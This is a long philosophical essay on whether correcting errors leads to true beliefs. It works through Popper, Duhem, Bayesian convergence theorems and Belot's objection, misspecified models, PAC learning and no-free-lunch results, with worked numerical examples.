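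People can sometimes detect errors in data even without the true values to check them against. Peirce noticed that far more men in the census gave their age as 21 than as 20, although people otherwise tend to give round numbers. He concluded that many men under 21 had overstated their age. A statistician can estimate how many did so and correct the table, making it more accurate than the answers it came from. But this requires some independent idea of how the ages should be distributed. The person who wrongly labelled "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true left no such pattern, so anyone who had only the label would have no reason to suspect it.

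Severity is an excellent standard for narrow claims, such as "this scale reads two grams too high" or "this treatment raises the risk of cancer". It is harder to apply to a theory of matter or gravity, because nobody knows all the ways such a theory could be false, or how likely a test would have been to reveal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes an argument against scientific realism based on the many theories that made successful predictions but were later abandoned as false. Critics of realism infer that today's successful theories will go the same way. Mayo can accept much of this history, since the progress she defends consists of well-tested experimental results rather than a series of ever truer theories. But premise 2 then becomes the much more modest claim that testing corrects the errors it would probably have revealed.

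### Refutation without proof

Karl Popper claimed less for testing than Peirce or Mayo. Mayo summarises his view as one on which people learn by deductive falsification. His starting point was a difference between two patterns of argument:

- If the theory is true, the prediction will come true. It didn't. So the theory is false.
- If the theory is true, the prediction will come true. It did. So the theory is true.

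We can validly infer that a theory is false from a false prediction, but not that it is true from a true prediction, because a false theory can make true predictions. Popper therefore thought that scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. He called a theory "corroborated" when it had survived severe attempts to refute it, but as Mayo explains, he meant this only as a report on its past performance. He denied that corroboration was positive evidence that a theory is correct, and he did not claim that his own method was reliable.

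Refutation can establish a truth when the list of possibilities is complete and finite. If one of four people must have taken the money and three have alibis, the fourth did it. But there are infinitely many grue hypotheses, so refuting a hundred of them still leaves infinitely many.

Quine thought that the problem would persist even if scientists had all possible evidence. He expected that "countless alternative theories would be tied for first place." Peirce avoided this problem in some passages by defining the truth as the opinion on which all investigators would ultimately agree, so that inquiry that reaches final agreement reaches the truth by definition. But this makes premise 2 true by changing its meaning, and it leaves open whether investigators would ever agree. *Epistemologies and Apologies* notes that Peirce later softened his own text on this point. He first wrote that followers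 of science "are fully persuaded" that investigation will settle every question they apply it to, and later that they "are animated by a cheerful hope" that it will.

Refutation is also less straightforward than Popper's pattern suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists almost never derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, for example about their instruments or about which other objects are nearby. If the prediction turns out false, it follows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

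Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice with the same theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and rejected the assumption that there were no unknown planets nearby. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and this time the fault was in Newton's theory. Further observations of Mercury made astronomers more certain that something was wrong, but did not show whether the fault was in the theory or in another assumption.

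Jon Dorling suggested in 1979 that scientists' own degrees of belief determine whether a failed prediction should count mainly against the theory or against an auxiliary assumption. If they begin much more confident of the theory, the failure will mostly lower their confidence in the assumption. Mayo objects that this solution follows simply from assuming that rational inference depends on personal degrees of belief. Le Verrier's predictions of Neptune and Vulcan support her objection. He had good reason to be confident of Newton's theory both times, but blaming the auxiliary assumption was right only for Neptune.

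Astronomers could tell the two cases apart because they could test the auxiliary assumption independently, by pointing a telescope at the place where the planet should have been. That fits Mayo's preference for asking one question at a time. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the telescopic search has auxiliary assumptions of its own, and a defender of Vulcan could always say that the planet was too faint to see. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that such a defence may be possible without being reasonable. He is surely right, but this means that scientists need judgement as well as logic to decide what a failed test has refuted. They may also need a rival theory. *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* quotes Thomas Kuhn's claim that scientists never reject one theory without accepting another, and most astronomers did keep Newton's theory until they had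 Einstein's.

### The arithmetic of survival

Even weak tests can expose a false hypothesis if they are repeated, provided that a failed test always counts against the hypothesis at fault. If each test has a 0.3 probability of exposing a certain false hypothesis, independently of the others, the hypothesis survives one test with probability 0.7, two with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and ten with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. None of these tests is severe, but ten of them together have a 97 per cent chance of finding the error. This is the best argument for Peirce's thesis.

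How well repeated testing eliminates false beliefs depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 0.7 probability of passing one test. If ten tests all use the same faulty instrument, and so always give the same verdict, the hypothesis also has a 0.7 probability of passing all ten.

The tests may also share a blind spot. Suppose that a fifth of all false hypotheses are wrong only about matters that none of the tests examines, while the tests expose the rest at the same rate as before. The proportion of false hypotheses that survive *n* tests is then

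0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ

This is 0.22 after ten tests and 0.201 after twenty, and it never falls below 0.2. Someone looking only at the results would see failures become rarer and finally stop, which is also what she would see if only true hypotheses were left.

The share of surviving hypotheses that are false depends on how many were false to begin with. If an inquirer starts with 100 true hypotheses and 900 false ones, 180 of the false ones lie in the blind spot. However long she goes on testing, at least 280 hypotheses will remain, and at least 180 of those will be false. Even after she has eliminated most of the false hypotheses, one that has passed every test will probably be false. Likewise, an error that never affects a model's training loss produces no gradient to correct it.

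More tests of the same kind don't help here, but different tests may. Peirce advised inquirers "to fortify one method of investigation by another", because two methods are likely to err in different ways, so if their results nearly agree, both are probably near the truth. The advice is sound as long as the methods really differ. For example, two surveys that both miss people without telephones can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

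The discussion so far has assumed that a true hypothesis never fails a test. In practice, true hypotheses occasionally fail through bad luck or laboratory error. Suppose that a true hypothesis fails each test independently with probability 0.05, and that the inquirer follows Popper's pattern strictly, rejecting any hypothesis that fails once. The true hypothesis survives ten tests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and a hundred tests with probability of about 0.006. If she keeps testing for long enough, she will almost certainly reject every true hypothesis she has.

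She can avoid this by pooling the results and rejecting a hypothesis only when its failures exceed a set limit. In a hundred tests, a true hypothesis will fail about 5 times and a false one that the tests can expose will fail about 30 times, so a limit between those numbers will separate them well.

| Number of tests | Reject after | A true hypothesis survives | A detectable false hypothesis survives |
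|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 failure | 0.60 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 2 failures | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 failure | 0.006 | almost never |
| 100 | 16 failures | over 0.9999 | 0.0004 |

With ten tests, the inquirer has to choose between discarding true hypotheses and keeping false ones. With a hundred, she can almost entirely avoid both errors, but only if she counts each hypothesis's failures instead of acting on each failure as it comes. Even then, she won't remove the false hypotheses in the blind spot, because they fail 5 per cent of the time, exactly as the true ones do.

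Pooling also requires a complete record. Suppose scientists test a false hypothesis 100 times and it fails 30 times, but 27 of the failures go unpublished. The journals will contain 70 successes and 3 failures, a failure rate of about 4 per cent. A reader who expects true hypotheses to fail 5 per cent of the time will see no reason to doubt this one, and publishing more results selected in the same way will make her more confident in it.

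Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, studied how far this kind of problem affects real science. He argued that science corrects itself by combining replication, in which researchers repeat earlier experiments, with meta-analysis, which pools the results. In his computer simulations of scientific communities, whether the same statistical methods led to a correct estimate depended on how the community was organised. Bruner and Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*, dispute his pessimism, arguing that science can correct itself if scientists are committed to seeking the truth and keep developing new methods of inference. Their argument is compatible with his simulations, since both conditions go beyond repeating the same tests.

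Even a complete and accurate record may not change what people believe. Von Hippel (2023), in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, observes that researchers keep citing influential findings that have failed to replicate, and largely ignore the failed replications. In these cases, the false belief survives even though someone has found the error and published it.

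## Bayesian learning with and without the truth among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability, which represents how strongly she believes it, and adjusts these probabilities whenever she observes something. She never has to decide how many failed tests are enough to reject a hypothesis, because each result makes it more or less probable. Theorems show that if she begins with a reasonably open mind, and the truth is among the hypotheses she considers, she will be certain that she will converge to the truth. They don't show that she will in fact converge, though many philosophers and statisticians have thought that an open-minded Bayesian learner is certain to.

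### Updating on evidence

Suppose the learner has a coin and knows that it lands heads either 30 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. Her *prior* probabilities, the ones she holds before any toss, are 50 per cent each, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Bayes' rule turns prior odds into *posterior* odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the observation under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)

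Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Two heads and a tail bring even odds to about 2 to 1. If the coin really lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the expected 80 heads in 100 tosses will bring her odds to more than 10²³ to 1 in favour of the truth. Even if she had started by thinking 30 per cent a million times more probable, the odds would still exceed 10¹⁷ to 1. But if she had given 80 per cent a prior probability of 0, no number of heads could have raised it.

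The ornithologist can learn this way too. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent probability to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens. Averaged over those proportions, the chance of seeing 999 black ravens in a row is 1 in 1,000. After 999 black ravens, her probability that all ravens are black is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 99 per cent. If the thousandth raven is white, that probability drops to 0, but until then she was almost sure of something false.

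### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, set out a version of the main theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1953. It has three conditions. The learner updates by Bayes' rule. The complete, infinite stream of data would settle whether the hypothesis H is true. And her probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that if infinitely many events exclude one another and somebody could list them, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Then:

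*With probability 1, the learner's probability for H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.*

Paul Lévy had already proved a similar theorem in 1937, which also covers estimates of quantities.

This result depends heavily on countable additivity, which, as Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) explain in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, allows the learner to approximate any such hypothesis H by a claim about finitely many observations. For any small number ε, there is a number *n* and a claim C about the first *n* observations such that she gives a probability of less than ε to C and H differing in truth value. After *n* observations she knows whether C is true. She should then expect her probability for H to be, on average, less than 2ε from the correct value of 0 or 1. Doob's and Lévy's theorems strengthen this from closeness on average to convergence on almost every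 individual stream of observations.

Some simple cases don't meet the condition that the data would settle the question. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) imagines someone who hears the results of a series of coin tosses and wants to know the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. She can learn the bias, but she can't learn the denomination from any sequence of heads and tails.

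The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner will find the truth whichever of her hypotheses is true. The statistician David Freedman studied this stronger result in 1963, for processes that repeat with fixed chances. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a coin or a die, the learner is practically certain to find the true chances if she gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small, even if she gives none to their exact value. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, this is not enough. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet leads the learner to become certain of the second when the first is true.

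This is a more serious counterexample to premise 2 than the gruesome rule. The learner's hypotheses include the truth, the data distinguish it from its rivals, and she updates on every observation exactly by Bayes' rule. Doob's theorem still holds, because she gave probability 0 to the set of hypotheses on which her method fails.

What the theorem guarantees therefore depends on whose probability it refers to. A learner who is certain from the start that a coin lands heads one time in three is also certain that she will converge to the truth, because she thinks she already knows it. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* reports the complaint, made by Clark Glymour in 1980 and John Earman in 1992, that such theorems describe what Bayesian learners believe will happen to their opinions, not what will actually happen. Brian Skyrms saw an advantage in this. In his view, a learner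 can't coherently be sceptical about her own learning, because she already believes with probability 1 that the actual data stream isn't one of the exceptions. This is a real result about coherence, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust her beliefs.

### Coming to agree

Leonard Savage and other Bayesians hoped to answer this worry by showing that learners with different priors would come to agree. Suppose one person is 99 per cent sure that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time, and another is 99 per cent sure that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Their probabilities for 80 per cent are 98 percentage points apart. If 80 per cent is right, a typical 20 tosses will include 16 heads, which multiplies each person's odds on 80 per cent by about 44,000. The first person is then 99.8 per cent sure of the truth and the second is almost certain, so the gap shrinks to about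 0.2 points.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general theorem of this kind in 1962. If two learners with countably additive probabilities see the same data and agree at the start about which events have probability 0, then each is certain that their disagreement will shrink to 0 as the data come in. Their disagreement is measured by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

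The condition about probability 0 is essential, because if the first person had ruled out 80 per cent altogether, no number of tosses would have brought the two together. Cisewski and colleagues suggest that each member of a group replace her prior with a mixture that gives at least a little weight to everyone else's. She can keep 99 per cent of the weight on her own prior and still satisfy the condition. The theorem concerns two learners, though, and the agreement that mathematicians can guarantee gets weaker as the range of opinions in a community grows.

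### Belot's charge

Belot thinks that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism. His argument concerns whether an endless sequence of 0s and 1s contains only finitely many 1s, a question that no method can settle for every sequence. He sets a low standard for a Bayesian learner, who succeeds if, from some point on, she gives the correct answer a probability of at least 1/2, or more than 1/2 if the correct answer is "no".

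A learner is *open-minded* about this question, in Belot's sense, if after any finite run of digits, some further finite run would leave her probability for "finitely many 1s" at a half or more, and another would leave it below a half. She is open-minded, for example, if she gives half of her probability to the hypothesis that the digits come from a fair coin and spreads the other half over a list of all the sequences with finitely many 1s. The first sequence on the list gets nine tenths of that half, the second nine hundredths, and so on.

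Suppose the first sequence on the list is all 0s and she sees ten 0s. A fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them, so her odds for "finitely many 1s" rise above 900 to 1. An adversary can now choose each digit to contradict the most probable sequence still on the list. Each such digit cuts her odds by a factor of at least five, and after five of them she again thinks "infinitely many 1s" more probable. The adversary can then follow some sequence still on the list until she changes her mind again. If he repeats this forever, she never settles on either answer.

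The adversary can do this to any open-minded learner. Belot then argues that such sequences are *typical*, a term from topology that can be explained with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite block of digits. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can make the result belong to it whatever the first player does. To defeat an open-minded learner, the second player only has to add, on each turn, digits that push the learner's probability up to a half and then more digits that push it below. The sequences on which the learner fails are therefore typical, although the learner gives them a total probability of 0.

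Belot objects that a Bayesian can't admit she might fail. Someone could reasonably choose a prior and still think it might fail, but Bayesianism forbids that doubt and so, he says, makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". He doesn't blame her for the failure itself, since every other open-minded method also fails on typical sequences.

Belot finds it implausible to reply that rational people shouldn't be open-minded about such questions, and offers a second case in which every Bayesian has the same problem. A forecaster gives a probability of snow each day, in a place where it snows exactly when her forecast is below 50 per cent. Her forecasts will never match the frequency of snow, however long she learns from the record. But she was certain at the outset that they would match in the long run, even though sequences on which they don't are typical.

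### Replies to Belot

Cisewski and colleagues reject the topological standard. They prove that in a typical sequence of coin tosses, the proportion of heads forever swings back and forth, coming arbitrarily close to 0 and to 100 per cent. Anyone who gave typical sequences a probability of 1 would have to expect this of every coin, and no evidence would change her mind. Even someone with the ordinary belief that a fair coin will land heads about half the time in the long run gives a probability of 0 to a typical set.

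Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot only has to claim that rational people may sometimes give typical failures a positive probability, not that they must. They are right, but the reply from Cisewski and colleagues still weakens the charge. If the frequency of heads never settles down in a typical sequence of coin flips, the fact that failure is typical gives us little reason to expect it. The part of Belot's charge that survives doesn't depend on topology. The learner's certainty that she will succeed comes from her own prior, and she would be just as certain with a bad prior.

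Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the trouble disappears if we consider learning from a finite number of observations, however large. No finite run of digits can show whether a sequence contains finitely or infinitely many 1s, but a million digits are enough to answer any question about the first million, and any learner who hadn't ruled out those digits in advance will get it right. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he conceded that standard probability theory can't properly express the idea that some hypotheses may stay out of reach however much evidence we collect, and proposed a nonstandard theory instead.

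In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) gives up countable additivity. An earlier reason to doubt it comes from Bruno de Finetti, who thought a person could reasonably regard a lottery with one ticket for every whole number as fair. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery because the tickets' probabilities would have to add up to 1, but equal probabilities add up to infinity if they are positive and to 0 if they are zero. A weaker rule that covers only finite sums allows the lottery.

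Under the weaker rule, what a learner believes about finite runs of tosses no longer determines what she believes about infinite sequences. Elga uses this to describe two coins. In any finite number of tosses, the first behaves like a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, but its frequency of heads over the whole infinite sequence is 90 per cent. For the second coin, the two percentages are swapped. The learner thinks she has one of these coins, with an even chance of each. If the frequency in the actual sequence approaches 90 per cent, then eventually about 90 per cent of the tosses she has seen will be heads. She will conclude that she has the second coin, and so become almost certain that the long-run frequency is 10 per cent. She can foresee this failure, so she can doubt that she will reach the truth.

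Cisewski and colleagues doubt that she is humble. After any number of tosses, she is sure that the coin's behaviour has yet to change, so she remains confident that her present opinion is correct. Gong and colleagues call a learner's probabilities *deceptive* if they converge to certainty in a falsehood. A learner may have given this a 30 per cent chance beforehand, but once she is certain, she will make the same decisions as someone who thought it impossible, because certainty of a falsehood feels no different from certainty of a truth. Their objection seems right to me only where action is concerned, since admitting in advance that one may be deceived does nothing to correct the deception.

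A Bayesian learner can be deceived even without strange coins. Suppose she draws balls from an urn and thinks that the order of the colours carries no information. De Finetti's theorem implies that she is then certain that the proportion of white balls will approach a limit. If the colours actually come in runs that keep doubling in length, the proportion has no limit. But no finite number of draws contradicts her belief, so she stays certain of it forever. Gong and colleagues prove that a learner who rules out no finite sequence of data can be deceived in the same way about any hypothesis she gives a probability of 1, unless it is true on every possible stream.

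### Which questions escape the charge

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) works out how far Belot's problem extends for learners who give every finite run of data positive probability. Such a learner converges to the truth on every stream when she is estimating a number whose binary digits arrive one by one. When some method can settle her question in the limit, she not only assigns probability 1 to converging to the truth but also does so on a typical set of streams.

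"Are all ravens black?" is a question of this kind. Suppose the ornithologist treats the colour of each raven like the toss of a fair coin. She then gives a probability of 0 to all ravens being black, so if they are all black, she never finds out. She is right on every other stream. The bold method and the Bayesian ornithologist who began with a probability of 10 per cent that all ravens are black both do better, because they succeed on every stream.

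At every higher level of complexity, however, Zaffora Blando finds problems on which success is atypical. Her results greatly narrow Belot's charge, because it can apply only to yes-or-no questions that no method of any kind could settle on every stream.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

So far the learner's hypotheses have included the truth. Now suppose she still thinks the coin lands heads either 30 or 80 per cent of the time, but it really lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Her model is misspecified, and no amount of updating can lead her to the truth. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly mild conditions, such a learner's probability concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*.

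If the true probability of each outcome *x* is *p*(*x*) and a hypothesis gives it the probability *q*(*x*), the divergence is

D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the possible outcomes. The divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the hypothesis has a greater logarithmic loss than the truth would have. This is the same loss as in the Canberra example. The divergence is 0 if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and otherwise it is positive.

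For the two hypotheses about the coin, it works out as follows:

- 30 per cent: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192
- 80 per cent: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

The second hypothesis is closer by about 0.087 per toss. Over 100 typical tosses, with 60 heads and 40 tails, this adds up to about 8.7, and e^8.7 is about 6,000. A learner who starts from even odds therefore ends with odds of about 6,000 to 1 for the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of 100-toss samples have so few heads that they favour the 30 per cent hypothesis instead. With 1,000 tosses, this happens in only about one sample in 200, and a typical sample gives odds of about 10³⁸ to 1 for 80 per cent.

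If the coin landed heads 80 per cent of the time, the chance of 60 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would be about 4 in a million, so a severe test of the kind Mayo recommends would reject that hypothesis. The Bayesian learner instead becomes surer of it, because Bayes' rule only compares her hypotheses with one another, and 60 heads would be even less likely if the coin landed heads 30 per cent of the time. Other people who consider only the same two hypotheses will come to agree with her, so their agreement is no evidence that she is right.

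The best available hypothesis may still be useful. A learner who believes in 80 per cent is right that the coin favours heads. But the best available hypothesis can also be wrong about which side the coin favours. If the true figure is 55 per cent, the coin still favours heads, but the divergences are about 0.135 for 30 per cent and 0.159 for 80 per cent, so she will converge on 30 per cent. After 1,000 typical tosses, she will give odds of about 35 billion to 1 that the coin favours tails.

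If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, she may never settle on either. Suppose that the coin is fair and that she starts with even odds between a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of heads. Each head multiplies her odds for 75 per cent by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. When heads lead by ten, she gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for 75 per cent, and when tails lead by ten, she gives the same odds for 25 per cent. If the tosses never end, each of these leads will almost certainly occur infinitely often, so she will keep swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

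Giving the truth a tiny prior probability would prevent all this. In the earlier example, the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If the learner gives this hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally between 30 and 80 per cent, the true hypothesis will overtake the 80 per cent hypothesis after about 125 typical tosses. After 200, it will be about 2,500 times as probable.

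But she can only do this for hypotheses she has thought of. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a form of Bayesianism in which a learner can add hypotheses as she goes. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal loses the usual guarantee of convergence to the true hypothesis, and offers a revised version that keeps a form of that guarantee. Even with this revision, somebody has to propose the true hypothesis before the evidence can favour it.

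## What finite data and gradient descent guarantee

Most of the theorems so far guarantee success only if the data never end. Peirce's urn was an exception, because the inquirer could work out how far off her estimate was likely to be after 100 draws. Statistical learning theory extends this kind of calculation to a learner who uses one finite sample to choose among many hypotheses. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in 1971, and Leslie Valiant developed a closely related theory in 1984.

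### Choosing a rule from a sample

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of a shopper who wants a rule for telling from colour and softness which mangoes at a market are good. She has already tasted a sample. The *risk* of a rule is its average loss on new cases from the same source as the sample. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the risk is the chance that the rule misjudges the next mango. She can't observe the risk, only the rule's *training error*, which is the share of her sampled mangoes that it gets wrong.

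Suppose she considers only rules of the form "good if at least this soft and at most this brown", with 1,024 possible cut-offs for softness and 1,024 for brownness. Her hypothesis space then contains 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2²⁰ rules, or about a million.

The easiest case is when some rule on her list is perfect. A rule with a risk above 5 per cent gets a random mango right with probability below 0.95, and gets *m* in a row right with probability below 0.95^*m*. The chance that at least one such rule gets all *m* right is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2²⁰ × 0.95^*m*. After 361 mangoes, this is below 1 per cent. So if she picks any rule that fits all 361, she has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting one with a risk of 5 per cent or less.

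Usually no rule on the list is perfect, and she has to compare rules that all make some mistakes. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers this case. For one rule, fixed in advance, the probability that its training error on *m* independent draws differs from its risk by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2*m*ε²)

For *N* rules, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most *N* times as large. If she wants that probability to be no more than δ, she can solve for the number of mangoes:

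*m* ≥ ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

With *N* = 2²⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 19.16 and the denominator is 0.005, so 3,833 mangoes are enough. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the training error of every rule on her list will then be within 5 percentage points of its risk.

This gives her a good reason to choose the rule with the lowest training error, which learning theorists call *empirical risk minimisation*. The rule she chooses may look up to 5 points better than it is, and the best rule on the list may look up to 5 points worse, so the risk of her rule is at most 10 points above the best available. To reduce that gap to 5 points, she needs 15,330 mangoes. If she instead doubles the number of rules, she needs only 139 more mangoes to keep each rule's training error within 5 points of its risk.

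Learning theorists call a hypothesis space *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if some method, given enough data, has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a hypothesis whose risk is within ε of the best in the space, for any positive ε and δ. The sample size needed may depend on ε and δ, but it must be the same for every possible source of data.

The definition also applies to infinite hypothesis spaces, such as all the straight lines that could divide good mangoes from bad ones on a chart of colour and softness. Learnability then depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points but not for four, so their dimension is 3. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) presents the central theorem that a hypothesis space is learnable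 if and only if this dimension is finite.

### What the guarantee covers

Unlike the ornithologist, the shopper knows in advance how much data she needs. But the 99 per cent applies to her method before she draws the sample. As Sterkenburg points out, she can strictly conclude from it only that a reliable method selected the particular rule she ends up with.

The proof also assumes that she draws the mangoes independently from one fixed source, which also supplies the mangoes she will judge later. Suppose she buys 4,000 mangoes in 40 crates of 100, and all the mangoes in a crate are alike. Then she has only 40 independent draws, and the margin widens from about 5 points to about 49.

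Low risk means few mistakes about mangoes only if the labels are correct too. If she gets her labels from the seller, who calls every yellow mango good, the theorem still holds, but she will learn from the same 3,833 examples to predict what the seller says, as in the Sydney example.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee is only about average loss. This is close to Goldman's reliability on the propensity reading, because it covers mangoes she hasn't seen. But a rule with a risk of 5 per cent could be wrong about every mango from one small grower. It could also predict well for reasons unrelated to what makes mangoes good. Sterkenburg reports Kevin Kelly's complaint that arguments from risk concern "passive prediction" rather than theoretical truth, and accepts it as a limit on the theory's scope.

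### No free lunch

The guarantee compares the shopper's rule with the best rule in her hypothesis space, and even that rule may be poor. According to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, no method can do well whatever the truth is.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty, using only his record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Whatever method he uses, it makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. His average error rate across the eight sequences is therefore one half, whether he expects each morning to be like the one before or expects the opposite.

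Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". If so, choosing the method that predicts best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that predicts worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert's average gives all eight histories the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the past is no evidence about the future. After two tasty mornings, for example, a third is exactly as likely to be tasty as not. No method can learn in such a world, so they all do equally badly. Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he hasn't justified his equal weights either.

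This criticism does not apply to a weaker theorem, which does not rely on an average. For every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version for samples that cover no more than half of the possible cases. In their version, every method has an expected risk of more than a quarter on some source where another method would make no mistakes.

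This resembles Hume's argument about induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard algorithms don't work from data alone. Empirical risk minimisation also takes a hypothesis space, which contains the user's assumptions. We can reasonably ask it to come close to the best hypothesis in any suitable space it is given, but not to succeed whatever the truth is. It meets this standard, and a method that picked the hypothesis with the most training errors would not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a *model-relative* justification.

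This is a good answer to Wolpert, but it offers little support for premise 2, that correcting errors leads to true beliefs. Pedro Domingos complained in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on how to select the hypothesis space, and Sterkenburg agrees. Sterkenburg thinks inquiry always starts from what people already accept, and they use the theory to go on from there. He also grants that engineers choose neural network designs largely by trial and error, without understanding well what those designs assume. The shopper can at least say which rules she has left out, but nobody can do that for a large network, so it's hard to tell what the network's success is relative to.

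### Is the assumption about the data circular?

Jinsook Kim and Jinho Kang go further and argue that the guarantee is circular. In *A Theory of Machine Learning*, Kim and Kang (2024) claimed that a machine could only satisfy the assumption of identically distributed data by first learning which data share a distribution. In *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Kim and Kang (2026) restrict this objection to cases where the machine is trying to learn a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Rain is compatible with a chance of 0.3 and with a chance of 0.9, so the weather never shows whether the forecast was correct. The usual assumption avoids this problem by treating all the days in the sample as if they had the same chance of rain, but the machine would already need to know the chances to pick out such days. Kim and Kang accept that the mathematical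 derivation is valid and useful in practice, but they deny that a machine relying on it has learned anything.

The charge of circularity seems mistaken. Someone who draws balls at random from an urn, replacing each one, assumes that the chance of drawing a white ball is constant, but she still has to look at the balls to find out whether that chance is 30 or 80 per cent. Kim and Kang's proof moves from the assumption that the chance is constant to the assumption that it has a particular value, without accounting for the difference.

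The assumption that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution needs support from outside the sample. An inquirer can check her record for trends and long runs, but no finite record rules out a later change in the distribution. The text used to train language models doesn't consist of independent draws, since websites copy one another.

Kim and Kang's own account of learning avoids the assumption by taking the true probability of a sentence to be its frequency in a complete record of everything people have said or written up to some date. An ideal machine could find that frequency by counting, but it would then have nothing left to predict. They leave open how to treat sentences that nobody has used yet.

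### Three parts of a network's error

By definition, empirical risk minimisation finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Gradient descent reduces training error in small steps and may not find that hypothesis. Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet therefore divided a trained model's *excess risk* into three parts. Excess risk is the amount by which the model's risk exceeds the lowest that any rule could achieve.

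Suppose that two mangoes can look alike and taste different, so that even the best conceivable rule is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The best rule in the hypothesis space is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the rule with the lowest training error 7 per cent, and the rule that training actually finds 10 per cent. The excess risk of 8 points then breaks down as follows:

| Part | Comparison | Points |
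|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | best rule in the space against the best conceivable rule | 3 |
| Estimation error | rule with the lowest training error against the best in the space | 2 |
| Optimisation error | rule that training finds against the one with the lowest training error | 3 |

Gradient descent has no effect on the approximation error, because engineers fix the design of the network before training starts. The shopper's rules can't reject a mango for being too soft, and training can't change that. Networks are far more flexible. George Cybenko and others proved in 1989 that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function of its inputs as closely as anyone likes. This makes it likely that a large network could represent a good rule, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

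### How far down gradient descent gets

If the slope of the loss never changes too abruptly, gradient descent with small enough steps must approach a *stationary point*, where the slope is zero. Suppose the slope changes by at most β per unit the parameters move, and the step size is 1/β. Each step then lowers the loss by at least the squared slope divided by 2β. Since the loss can't fall below 0, the squared slope must be at most 2β/*T* times the starting loss at least once in *T* steps. With β = 1 and a starting loss of 0.69, 10,000 steps are enough to bring the slope down to 0.012 at least once.

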